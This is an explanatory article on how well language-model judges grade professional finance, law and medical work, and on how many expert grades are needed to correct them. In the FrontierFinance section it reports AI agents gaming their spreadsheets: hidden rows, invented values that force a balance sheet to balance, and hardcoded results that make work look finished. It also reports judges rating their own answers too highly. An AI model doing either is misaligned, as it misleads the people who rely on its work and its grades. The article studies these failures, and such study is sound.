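*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,100 finance and law questions from Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. The questions come with 19,356 criteria, and 182 professionals contributed to the set. To choose a judge, the researchers had two experts and three models decide whether responses to 101 of the questions met each criterion.

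o4-mini and GPT-4.1 each had an average kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, compared with 0.589 among the experts themselves and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. By macro-F1, the experts agreed with each other slightly better than any of the three models agreed with them. With 101 tasks, these differences are small enough that o4-mini and GPT-4.1 probably agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper.

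PRBench also reports 93.9% agreement between experts, but this figure measures how often independent experts agreed with the criteria in the rubrics. Experts could accept nearly every criterion and still disagree fairly often about whether a response met it, as the kappa of 0.589 suggests.

Two medical benchmarks have similar results. In *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 as a judge of health conversations, using criteria that physicians had also marked. In *MedHELM* (2025), Bedi, Cui and colleagues compared a jury of three models with clinicians.

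| Study | Work graded | Judge | Measure | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 208 tasks from 44 occupations | Grader based on GPT-5 | Agreement, with half credit for a tie against a win or loss | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Responses to 101 finance and law tasks | o4-mini | Cohen's kappa | 0.603 | 0.589 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | The same responses | o4-mini | Macro-F1 | 0.801 | 0.813 |
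| Arora and colleagues | Health conversations | GPT-4.1 | Macro-F1 | 0.709 | Judge above the average physician in five of seven themes |
| Bedi and colleagues | Open-ended medical answers | Jury of three models | Intraclass correlation | 0.47 | 0.43 |

In the table, model judges appear to agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. This is less reassuring for several of the studies, where the experts themselves agreed only moderately.

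When clinicians agree little with each other, even a crude grader can match them. In MedHELM, Bedi and colleagues also tested BERTScore, a program that measures how similar an answer's words are in meaning to those of a reference answer. Its correlation with the clinicians was 0.44, so it too agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with each other, but few hospitals would conclude that a similarity measure can replace a doctor's review.

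In ProfBench, NVIDIA's benchmark with expert rubrics, Wang and colleagues chose a judge whose macro-F1 was close to o4-mini's in PRBench, but their specialists agreed with each other almost perfectly. The two judges were similarly accurate, yet the one in PRBench looks level with experts and the one in ProfBench looks well behind them, mainly because the ProfBench experts were more consistent. The comparison is rough because the tasks and judges were different, but it suggests that readers should check how well the experts agreed with each other before interpreting a claim that a judge has reached "human-level agreement".

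These results apply only to the judges that the researchers tested. Artificial Analysis grades the original HealthBench with GPT-4.1 but uses GPT-5.4 for HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 health conversations, so the physicians' check of GPT-4.1 is weak evidence about the second benchmark's scores. GPT-5.4 is probably the better judge, but some of the scores are close. OpenAI reports 63.4% on HealthBench Professional for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A bias much smaller than that of the small judge in ProfBench could reorder these three.

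### A judge can be consistent and still biased

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an output because it comes first or second. Researchers test for it by showing the judge the same two outputs in both orders. An unbiased judge should pick the same output each time.

Early model judges often changed their verdict when the order of the two answers was swapped. Zheng and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar answers to the MT-Bench questions, a hard test because a judge has little besides order to base a choice on. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs. Claude-v1 did so for only 23.8%, and it favoured whichever answer came first 75% of the time.

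Repeating a comparison in the same order won't reveal position bias. A judge that always chose the first output would give the same verdict on every run, so its reliability would be perfect, but it would agree with experts only half the time if the order were random. A partly biased judge is harder to spot. Suppose a judge picks the first output regardless of content in 30% of comparisons and agrees with an expert in 90% of the rest. Its overall agreement is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 90% = 78%, which many evaluators would accept.

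In June 2026, Norman and colleagues reported on 21 model judges and about 541,000 judgements. Two of the judges were highly repeatable but strongly position-biased. An evaluator who tested them only by rerunning each comparison would have thought them excellent.

Norman and colleagues also found that on MT-Bench, kappa was 33 to 41 points below raw agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, this gap equals the share of comparisons on which the graders disagree, so raw agreement would be 59% to 67% and kappa only 0.18 to 0.34. The real chance level may differ from 50%, but agreeing with people on about two-thirds of two-way choices clearly overstates how much a judge has learned.

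Evaluators can reduce position bias by running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the verdict stays the same. This doubles the number of judgements and leaves more ties. Random ordering, as in GDPval-AA, needs only one judgement per comparison and, over many comparisons, stops the bias from consistently helping one model. But it doesn't correct individual verdicts, so a bank that asks a judge which of two credit memos to send to a client should run the comparison both ways.

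### Where averages hide failures

Model judges agree most closely with experts when the questions are narrow and there are enough verdicts for mistakes to cancel out, as in ProfBench. This agreement may be enough to rank models that differ widely in performance.

The averages are least informative about serious and rare mistakes. PRBench's criteria have weights from −10 to +10 points, but the agreement study counts each verdict equally. On a rubric with 17 criteria, about the average for PRBench, a judge that always got the one critical criterion wrong and the rest right would still agree with a perfect grader 94% of the time.

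GDPval has the same weakness. About 3% of GPT-5's losing submissions were catastrophic, a category that includes any work that could get a patient hurt or a client defrauded. These were less than 2% of all its comparisons with professionals, so a grader that preferred GPT-5's work in every one of them would lose less than two percentage points of agreement. That loss is well under half the gap between how often OpenAI's automated grader agrees with experts and how often experts agree with each other.

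## Can a model grade work it could not do itself?

A judge's average agreement with experts includes both questions the judge could have answered itself and questions it would have got wrong. Benchmark makers increasingly choose questions that leading models get wrong, as in GDP.pdf, so a judge drawn from those models would often be grading work it could not do.

Supporters of model judges reply that checking work is often easier than doing it. An accountant may need an afternoon to find out why a ledger doesn't balance, but she can confirm a duplicate payment in a minute once a colleague points it out. Critics reply that she can do this only because she knows what a correct ledger looks like. A judge that would not have adjusted for a $60 million tax refund will pass a memo that also omits the adjustment, and may fail one that includes it.

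### When checking is easier than doing

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that if a question has one correct answer, a model that can produce it can also check other answers by comparing them with its own. But a model that can only check answers might have to try an enormous number of candidates before finding the right one. When a question has many correct answers, producing one can be easier than checking whether a given answer is correct. The paper compares this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge can be hard to locate. Similarly, writing one acceptable credit memo may be easier than deciding whether each of 500 memos is acceptable.

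In advanced mathematics, the evidence suggests that models are better at checking solutions than writing them. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three models by having each write solutions to difficult problems and then check its own steps, which people also marked. The share of steps that each model checked correctly was consistently higher than the share it had written correctly. This is a low bar, though, because a model that approved every step would match the human marks on exactly the steps it had written correctly, making the two shares equal.

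Checking an answer may be no easier than producing one when the question is factual. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier study that found no gap between answering and checking on a set of factual questions. This makes sense, since a model that doesn't know when a company changed its auditor can't tell whether a date is right by looking at it.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tests the critics' argument more directly. It separates the flawed responses a model could repair alone from those it could repair only with a user's feedback. The model then chose between two repairs by a smaller model, one made with the feedback and one without. Its accuracy was 15.5 percentage points lower on the responses it had needed feedback to repair.

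### A finance test with four kinds of answer key

The most detailed study of the problem is *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026), from Kensho, an AI company owned by S&P Global. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full answers for the study. Each took about an hour to write and check.

One question asks how a two-year telephone lease starting on 1 April 2023 affects a company's accounts for 2023. The company pays $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year of the lease. The total is $21,000 over 24 months, so the expense for the nine months to December is $7,875, although the company has paid only $3,000 by then. A judge that treated payments as expenses would mark an answer of $3,000 as correct.

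Six models answered these questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, giving 1,200 responses. Three people marked each response, counting it as wrong if it contained any error. The professionals who wrote the finance questions marked the responses to them. The agreement figures exclude the 14% of responses on which the markers reached no clear verdict, so they are probably somewhat higher than a judge would achieve on the full set.

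Five of the six models then acted as judges. In one of the tests, a judge saw a correct and an incorrect response to the same question and had to pick the correct one, with the two shown in both orders. Its prompt contained no reference answer, the judge's own answer, or the professional's. These are the results for GPT-4o, the best of the models at answering the finance questions:

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Kappa with experts, questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Kappa with experts, questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly |
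|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| A person's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o was a good judge on questions it could answer correctly, even without a reference answer. On the others it did little better than chance, and consulting its own answer seems to have made its judgments worse, as one would expect if it was comparing responses with its own mistake. Giving it a person's answer restored most of the agreement. The pattern was similar for the other four judges and when judges marked one response at a time.

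A wrong reference answer can be worse than none. The researchers edited the professionals' answers so that they looked the same but reached a false conclusion. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' agreement with the experts (overall kappa) was 0.69 when they were given the original human answers, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the altered answers.

This is a practical worry because evaluators use models to write answer keys. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench supplies as references for its mathematics and reasoning questions, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. Zheng and colleagues had reduced GPT-4's grading failures by giving it its own solution to work from, but that remedy depends on the solution being right.

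All five judges date from 2024, and current models would answer many of the 160 questions correctly. The individual figures are therefore out of date, but the pattern may still hold. A better model judges poorly on fewer questions, but benchmark makers keep replacing the questions that models have learned to answer.

### Financial models that take 18 hours to build

Three of the same researchers tested a newer judge on much longer work. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) contains 25 tasks in which an agent must build a complete financial model in a spreadsheet, such as one for the buyout of the games company Electronic Arts. Finance professionals did ten of the tasks and took 18.3 hours on average, compared with about one hour for GPT-5.4.

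People graded those ten tasks, taking more than 2.5 hours on each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the AI agents' work on all 25 tasks. It had the experts' rubric, a tool for looking up company filings and another for reading and analysing spreadsheets.

| Who built the financial model | Score from people, 10 tasks | Quicker to rebuild than to correct, of 10 | Score from Sonnet 4.6, 25 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
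| Finance professionals | 77.2% | 1 | |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 2 | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 6 | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | | | 63.5% |

The gaps of 17 and 21 points are only rough, because the two sets of scores cover different numbers of tasks. But the researchers also compared the judge directly with the human graders and found that it consistently overrated the agents' work. Sonnet's score of 83.0% for Opus would suggest spreadsheets that need some tidying, but the people who graded ten of them would have redone six from scratch.

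Some of the faults were easy to miss. One agent built about 88 hidden rows, with labels in white text, to imitate a function that spreadsheets already have. In other cases, agents made a balance sheet balance by inserting invented values. A judge that only checked whether the two sides were equal would pass such a sheet. Agents also typed in results where a formula belonged, so the spreadsheet looked finished but would not update when someone changed an assumption.

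The correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores was 0.63 with the rubric and 0.20 without it. This comparison slightly overstates the rubric's benefit, because someone with no financial expertise wrote the judge's instructions for the version without a rubric. Even with the rubric, the human scores account for only about 40% of the variation in the judge's scores. Correlation, like Kendall's tau, also does not measure overrating.

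The human grades also have a weakness, because a finance expert graded the professionals' spreadsheets while trained data annotators, supervised by a finance analyst, graded the agents'. The annotators had finance degrees but little experience of building such spreadsheets from scratch. Their scores correlated at 0.965 with the lead expert's, which suggests that they ranked the work similarly, but a difference in strictness between the two groups could still account for part of the gap between people and agents.

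### Clinical answers that experts had failed

In medicine, *CLExEval* (Ajmal, Roy et al., 2026) tested judges only on bad answers. Two models diagnosed 40 rare cases, each in five versions with progressively less information. A panel of two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the answers on seven qualities. The researchers collected 142 failures, which had human scores of 0.25 or less out of 1, and counted how many each judge gave at least 0.75.

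| Judge | Failures approved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 80 of 141 | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 126 of 142 | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model | 138 of 138 | 100% |

The judges were given the correct diagnosis, but in one case they still gave full marks to a wrong final answer. The model's reasoning mentioned signs of a blockage at the exit of the stomach, which was the correct diagnosis, but its final answer placed the blockage in the duodenum, the first part of the intestine.

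These are small or old models, and no evaluator would choose them for an important benchmark today. The test also has no good answers, so a judge that failed everything would have scored highest. The 142 failures involved all seven qualities, including how well an answer weighed alternative diagnoses, so knowing the diagnosis would not have been enough to identify every one. Even so, the result weakens the idea that a reference answer is enough by itself. The judges in *No Free Labels* had a full worked answer to compare with each response, whereas those in the clinical test had to find the fault in a long, fluent argument that sometimes contained both the right diagnosis and the wrong one.

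### Do models favour their own answers?

Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and saw signs that it favoured its own spreadsheets, so they left it out of their analysis of how much text each agent processed for the score it achieved. Sonnet had scored its own work slightly above that of Opus, a larger model from the same family. Experts did not grade Sonnet's work, so the size of any bias is unknown.

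Self-preference is hard to measure because a model may prefer its own answer for the good reason that it is better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoid this by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. For an answer by model $j$, the bias is

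$$D_j = \bar{r}_{\text{others}} - r_j$$

where $r_j$ is the rank that the model gave its own answer and $\bar{r}_{\text{others}}$ is the average rank from the other seven judges. If the others put an answer fourth on average and its author put it second, the bias is two places.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Some of those answers ranked among the weakest. The bias appeared with and without a rubric, and naming the models behind the answers reduced it by only 0.09 places. It was about half as large in simulated patient consultations. The bias was measured only against other models' rankings, so this comparison can't show which ranking a doctor would have endorsed.

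Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use criteria that software can verify, such as whether code passes its tests, so a wrong judgement is plainly an error and not a matter of taste. When an output had failed a criterion, judges could be more than 50% more likely to mark it as met if the output was their own. On HealthBench, the same bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, far more than the gaps between the leading models on HealthBench's successor.

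Self-preference may be partly the same problem as shared misconceptions. A model that misreads a lease will give the wrong expense as a candidate and approve it as a judge, even if it neither recognises nor favours its own style. The results in *No Free Labels* fit this explanation. Judges were more likely to pass a wrong response if it was their own. This difference was largest when they had no reference answer or used their own, and smaller when a person had written the reference. If this explanation is right, hiding the models' names will do little to reduce self-preference, and choosing a judge from a developer with no model in the comparison will help only to the extent that the judge's mistakes differ from those of the models it grades.

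### How far a reference answer goes

A grader who has a reference answer to a finance or law question only has to judge whether two texts agree. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, two researchers without special legal training could grade GPT-4o's answers reliably (kappa 0.88 between them) because they had the official answer and the relevant documents. A model judge using the references agreed with the human verdict on 88.3% of answers. It passed only about 3% of the answers that people had marked wrong, but failed 15% of those they had marked right, typically because an answer was true but less specific than the reference.

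That direction is safer for a bank deciding whether to trust a model, but it penalises models that answer correctly in fewer words.

Experts may not have to write every reference. In *No Free Labels*, GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed as correct worked nearly as well as human-written references, with a kappa of 0.61 against 0.69, and the difference could be due to chance. Checking an answer should take less time than writing one, but this helps only when some model gets the answer right. Experts would still have to write references for the questions that no model can answer, where a judge most needs them.

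Judges also don't always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with different answers and told judges to grade against them. The judges became less accurate, but the loss almost vanished when the new reference matched the answer the judge would have given itself. They could evidently follow the instructions, but tended to rely on their own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference.

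A judge model's willingness to overrule the reference answer is sometimes an advantage. Some of the judges in *No Free Labels* marked a correct response as correct even though the answer key had been altered to be wrong. But a judge may also overrule a correct reference. If a company restates last year's revenue or a tax authority changes a rule after the model's training has ended, an expert's up-to-date reference will contradict what the model learned, and the judge might mark an outdated answer as correct.

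### Calculators, filings and fixed rules

A judge that lacks the knowledge to check a figure may be able to look it up. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025), a review of such methods, describes a test on 55 software development tasks. A judge that could inspect each step of an agent's work differed from the majority of human graders on 0.3% of decisions, compared with 31% for a plain model judge. Software suits this approach because a judge can run a program and see whether it works.

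In finance, checking arithmetic and accounting rules would probably catch few errors. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 190 wrong answers by financial agents and found only two in which the main fault was arithmetic or a broken accounting rule. In 145, the agent had used missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, and in 32 it had used the wrong definition or method. One agent, for example, divided the revenue of a Caterpillar division by the company's total revenue and got 19.1%, when it should have divided by the revenue of the reportable divisions and got 17.5%. The agent had found both totals and divided correctly, so a calculator would not have caught the error. A model classified the errors and nobody checked its work, but the proportions are so lopsided that moderate mislabelling would not change the conclusion.

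Their system therefore uses a model only to extract claims, figures and sources. It then applies fixed rules to compare these with the tables in company filings, check that periods and units match, and accept the answer, reject it or abstain. They tested the system and a plain judge on the 190 wrong answers and 167 correct ones from the same collection. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

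| | Wrong answers accepted, of 190 | Correct answers accepted, of 167 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 120 | 155 |
| FinVerify | 21 | 69 |

The rules stopped most of the bad answers, but also most of the good ones. FinVerify rejected 65 correct answers and abstained on another 33. A bank might accept this if people reviewed everything the system did not approve, but it would then save them little work. A benchmark could not use FinVerify as it stands, because models would lose marks for correct answers.

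The comparison is also uneven because the plain judge saw the agents' work but not the underlying filing tables. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they tested the system on the same answers they had used to derive their error types. A judge that could see the tables would probably have done better, but the FrontierFinance judge had access to filings and a spreadsheet tool and still gave scores that were too high.

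The judge in BankerToolBench could assess tasks beyond the agents it graded, seemingly because bankers' rubrics had already divided the work into parts that a model could check. None of the agents' work was ready for a client, but Lau and colleagues report that the judge, which has the same software as the agents, matched bankers' verdicts on 88.2% of criteria, compared with 84.6% agreement among the bankers. Its results also barely changed between runs.

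### Will a mixed panel catch what one judge misses?

Vals AI uses judges from three developers for its finance benchmark, and many evaluators hope that such a panel will correct its members' errors. This works if the members make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much judges' mistakes differ, using nine models from seven families and 1,000 items from each of three datasets. For most items, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer is the majority view of 100 people.

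If $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, $k$ judges are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

independent votes. On the main dataset the correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. With the same correlation, a panel of three would be worth about 1.7.

On that dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If judges with the same error rates had made their errors independently, fewer than one such item would be expected. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped.

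The task is very different from professional work, and people disagree about many of the items, so the correlation in finance could be higher or lower. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a panel's unanimous verdict as proof. If three models learned from similar textbooks that free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending, all three may fail to account for the refund.

Pombal and colleagues found that panels reduced self-preference but did not remove it. The reduction matters when the judges' developers are competing for first place. A panel also protects an evaluator who doesn't know which judge is best. Yu describes panels whose members take different roles and debate before they decide. One of these raised the correlation with human ratings by about 10 to 16% over a single judge. The gain depended on giving each member a different role, and it was measured on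 ratings of open-ended answers and dialogue, not on finding errors that require expert knowledge.

### Is the gap closing?

Using a better judge is the simplest response to all these results, but it can't fully address them because when the model under test is the best available, any judge is either a weaker model or the same one.

Expert material can make up for a weaker judge. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) grades spreadsheets built by agents running on models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and even its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did clearly worse than those models at the tasks. The judge is given a correct workbook and a rubric, and it was right 92% of the time when measured against 408 expert annotations.

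The judge also caught an error that a check of the final number would have missed. An agent had added up the wrong four quarters of a company's earnings, but the quarters were so similar that the result came out as expected. The judge failed the formula anyway and noted that, by coincidence, the error had not changed the answer.

That is better than the FrontierFinance judge, even though the FrontierFinance judge was a newer model. The two studies used different measures, so they can't be compared exactly, but a likely reason is that Yen and colleagues gave their judge a finished workbook to compare with. Five people with MBAs or experience in finance spent more than 700 hours on the criteria, the planted errors and the annotations. In the published breakdown of 12 workbooks, the judge was wrong about the final calculations in three, a much worse record than its overall accuracy. The newest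 agents don't seem to be among the 12, so it is less certain how well the judge handles their work.

In *FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search for financial information, the judge GLM-5.1 also uses expert criteria, and it checks one small item at a time, such as a value, its unit or its period. On 50 responses, it reached a kappa of 0.82 with labels that eight finance experts had agreed on.

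There is less sign of progress for judges that have only their own knowledge. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that a stronger checker helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On the hardest ones, GPT-4o was hardly more useful than a much smaller model. Both models are now old. *Task Matters* (2025) found that when GPT-4o judged with a reference answer and disagreed with people, it tended to favour its own knowledge. The paper argues that stronger models may do this more, based on how the newer GPT-5.2 handled conflicts between a text and its own knowledge. That evidence is indirect, because handling such conflicts is not the same as grading.

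A bank can test whether its own judge model grades reliably on tasks the model cannot do. It could have the judge attempt each task before grading it, have an analyst mark those attempts, and then calculate the judge's agreement with experts separately for the tasks it got right and the tasks it got wrong. If agreement is much lower on the tasks it got wrong, those tasks need an expert's reference answer or an expert's grade.

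## How many expert grades does an evaluation need?

The number of answers a bank's analysts need to grade to check a model judge depends on what the bank wants to know. With a couple of hundred expert grades, the bank can correct the judge's average score. It can test whether the judge is a fair substitute for another analyst by having three analysts grade each of about a hundred answers. Showing that a serious error occurs in fewer than one answer in a thousand takes about 3,000 grades.

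### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose a judge grades 10,000 of a model's answers and passes 72% of them. The bank draws another 200 answers at random from the same source. The judge passes 70% of these, but the analysts pass 61%. The judge's pass rate was nine points too high on the shared sample, so the bank subtracts nine points from 72% and estimates that its analysts would pass 63% of the model's answers.

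This method is called prediction-powered inference and dates from 2023. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, apply it to the evaluation of models. If $s$ is an expert's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and $\tilde{s}$ is the judge's, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

The first term is the judge's pass rate on the $N$ answers that it grades alone. The second is the expert's grade minus the judge's, averaged over the $n$ answers that both grade. If both sets of answers come from the same distribution, the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions. If the 200 shared answers came from last year's model or from easier questions, the nine-point correction might be wrong for the 10,000 that the judge grades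 alone.

The variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde{s})}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s - \tilde{s})}{n}$$

Suppose the judge wrongly passed 13% of the shared answers and wrongly failed 4%, for a net error of nine points. The variance of $s - \tilde{s}$ is then 0.17 − 0.09², or about 0.162. Dividing by 200 gives 0.00081, and the first term adds only 0.00002. The standard error is the square root of the total, about 2.9 points.

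The 200 expert grades alone would have a standard error of 3.4 points. Without the judge, experts would need to grade about 287 answers to reduce it to 2.9 points, so the judge's 10,000 grades are equivalent to about 87 extra expert grades. A million machine grades would barely reduce the error further, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 answers that both the experts and the judge graded.

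The bank can do somewhat better by giving the judge less weight. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, combine the corrected estimate with the experts-only estimate, using a weight $\lambda$ that the method chooses from the data. The best weight is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s, \tilde{s})}{(1 + n/N)\operatorname{Var}(\tilde{s})}$$

In the example, it is about 0.67. A judge whose verdicts had nothing to do with the experts' would get a weight of zero.

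| Estimate | Pass rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's 10,000 grades, uncorrected | 72% | 0.4 points |
| 200 expert grades alone | 61% | 3.4 points |
| Corrected estimate | 63% | 2.9 points |
| Corrected estimate with the best weight | 62% | 2.7 points |

The uncorrected figure looks by far the most precise, but its standard error doesn't include the judge's bias. With the best weight, the judge improves precision as much as about 134 extra expert grades would. This is useful, but a standard error of one point would still take about 1,500 expert grades, compared with nearly 2,400 without the judge. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning such studies.

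Boyeau and colleagues tested the method on five image classifiers, using each classifier's own confidence in place of a judge. The correction made the labelled sample as informative as one about 50% larger. It also produced more accurate rankings when they tuned the weight.

The bank can't assume that the nine-point correction holds for another model, because a judge's bias can differ widely between models, as it did in ProfBench. Comparing ten models could therefore require ten shared samples, with 2,000 expert grades in total.

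*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead bases its estimate on how often a judge passes good answers and how often it passes bad ones. The judge in the example passes 93% of good answers and 33% of bad ones, so in the simplest version of this idea, a pass rate of 72% implies that about 64% of the answers are good. These rates may not hold if a bank reuses them for a new model, because a judge that easily spots one model's mistakes may miss another's.

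### Why a judge can't do much better than double the data

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that a more sophisticated correction often can't save much more expert time.

They first show that the saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. The factor by which a judge can multiply the value of the expert grades is at most

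$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

In the bank's example, $\rho^2$ is 0.41 and the factor is 1.7. With 200 expert grades, the estimate can be at most as precise as one based on about 340 expert grades alone, however many answers the judge grades.

Their main theorem concerns models that are at least as good as the judge. Let $b$ be the share of the model's answers that experts would pass, and let $A$ be the share of answers on which the judge agrees with the experts. If

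$$0.5 \le A \le b$$

then $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the factor is at most two. The theorem assumes that verdicts are pass or fail and that experts grade a random sample. It covers every unbiased method that uses only the two sets of verdicts, without a model of how they depend on the question. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit of two to prediction-powered inference when the judge gives a probability instead of a yes or no.

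The condition $A \le b$ represents a judge that is no better than the model it grades. This interpretation is exact when a question has two possible answers and the judge uses its own answer as the key, because $A$ is then the judge's accuracy and $b$ is the model's. For other tasks, the comparison makes sense if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

The limit holds because a judge that meets the theorem's condition agrees with the experts no more often than a judge that passes every answer, which agrees with them on a share $b$ of the answers.

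Suppose 90 of 100 answers are good and the judge agrees with the experts on 90, so it makes ten mistakes. If those mistakes were passing the ten bad answers, the judge passed everything and can't distinguish good answers from bad. The most useful judge with ten mistakes would fail all ten bad answers and ten good ones, so its fails would be right only half the time. In this best case the factor is 1.8, twice the model's pass rate of 0.9, so it approaches two only when the model is almost always right.

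High agreement is therefore a poor guide to how much expert work a judge can save. A judge that passed a random 90% of these answers would agree with the experts 82% of the time and have the right average score, but it would save no expert work. Even with 90% agreement, a model's average score can be off by up to ten points in either direction, so two models less than 20 points apart could be ranked in the wrong order.

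Low agreement can be harmless if the judge's errors affect every model alike. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that knew the right answer only 60% of the time and otherwise chose a wrong one at random, and it still ranked the models almost perfectly. Real judges' mistakes are less random. Another test used GPT-4's answers as the key to grade a stronger Claude model and invented versions of it with some mistakes corrected. The better versions ranked lower because they correctly answered more of the questions that GPT-4 had got wrong.

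Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. The savings factor stayed below two for pass-or-fail verdicts except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Splitting MMLU by subject changed little. GPT-4 never reached a factor of two when judging Claude, and Claude exceeded it in only 6 subjects when judging GPT-4. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem also applies to newer ones.

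The theorem means that a bank testing a new model that is as good as the judge still needs at least 500 expert grades where it would otherwise need 1,000.

An automated judge can reduce the number of expert grades needed by more if judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum reduction rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Giving the judge an expert's rubric or reference answer may make it this accurate, but the actual reduction can be smaller than the maximum. In the bank's example, the judge disagrees with experts on 17% of answers while the model fails 39%, so the limit of two doesn't apply, but the reduction is still only a factor of 1.7.

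Many professional benchmarks are so hard that models fail most tasks, and the theorem as stated doesn't cover pass rates below 50%. But a similar limit applies, because the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts' grades stays the same if passes and fails are swapped in both. When a model passes 30% of tasks, a judge has to agree with experts more than 70% of the time to reduce the number of expert grades needed by more than half, because a judge that failed everything would agree with them 70% of the time.

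### Rules for accepting a judge

The correction still works with a bad judge, but it saves fewer expert grades. An evaluator who wants to use the judge's individual verdicts uncorrected needs a rule for deciding whether the judge is good enough, and there is no agreed kappa or F1 threshold for this.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether the judge would be at least as good a choice as hiring another person, once its lower cost is taken into account. Their test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 outputs. It works as follows:

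1. Set one expert aside. For each output, calculate how closely the judge agrees with the remaining experts, and how closely the excluded expert agrees with them. For pass-or-fail grades, this is the share of remaining experts who gave the same verdict.
2. Calculate the share of outputs on which the judge does at least as well as the excluded expert, and the share on which the expert does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
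3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the expert's share minus a margin, $\varepsilon$. The margin reflects the judge's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for every expert, and adjust the results for the number of tests.
5. Accept the judge if it wins against at least half of the experts.

Suppose three analysts grade 100 memos. The judge agrees with the second and third analysts better than the first analyst does on 7 memos, worse on 12, and equally well on 81. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 88% and the first analyst's is 93%. The judge wins easily with a margin of 0.2 but loses with a margin of 0.1, because the result is no longer significant. A pass can therefore mean that the judge is slightly worse than an analyst but cheap enough to be worth using, so a bank should choose the margin before it sees the results.

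Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. At least one model passed the test on nine of them with some form of prompt. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version of the test that doesn't require the same people to grade every output. This suits a bank whose analysts each grade whichever outputs they receive.

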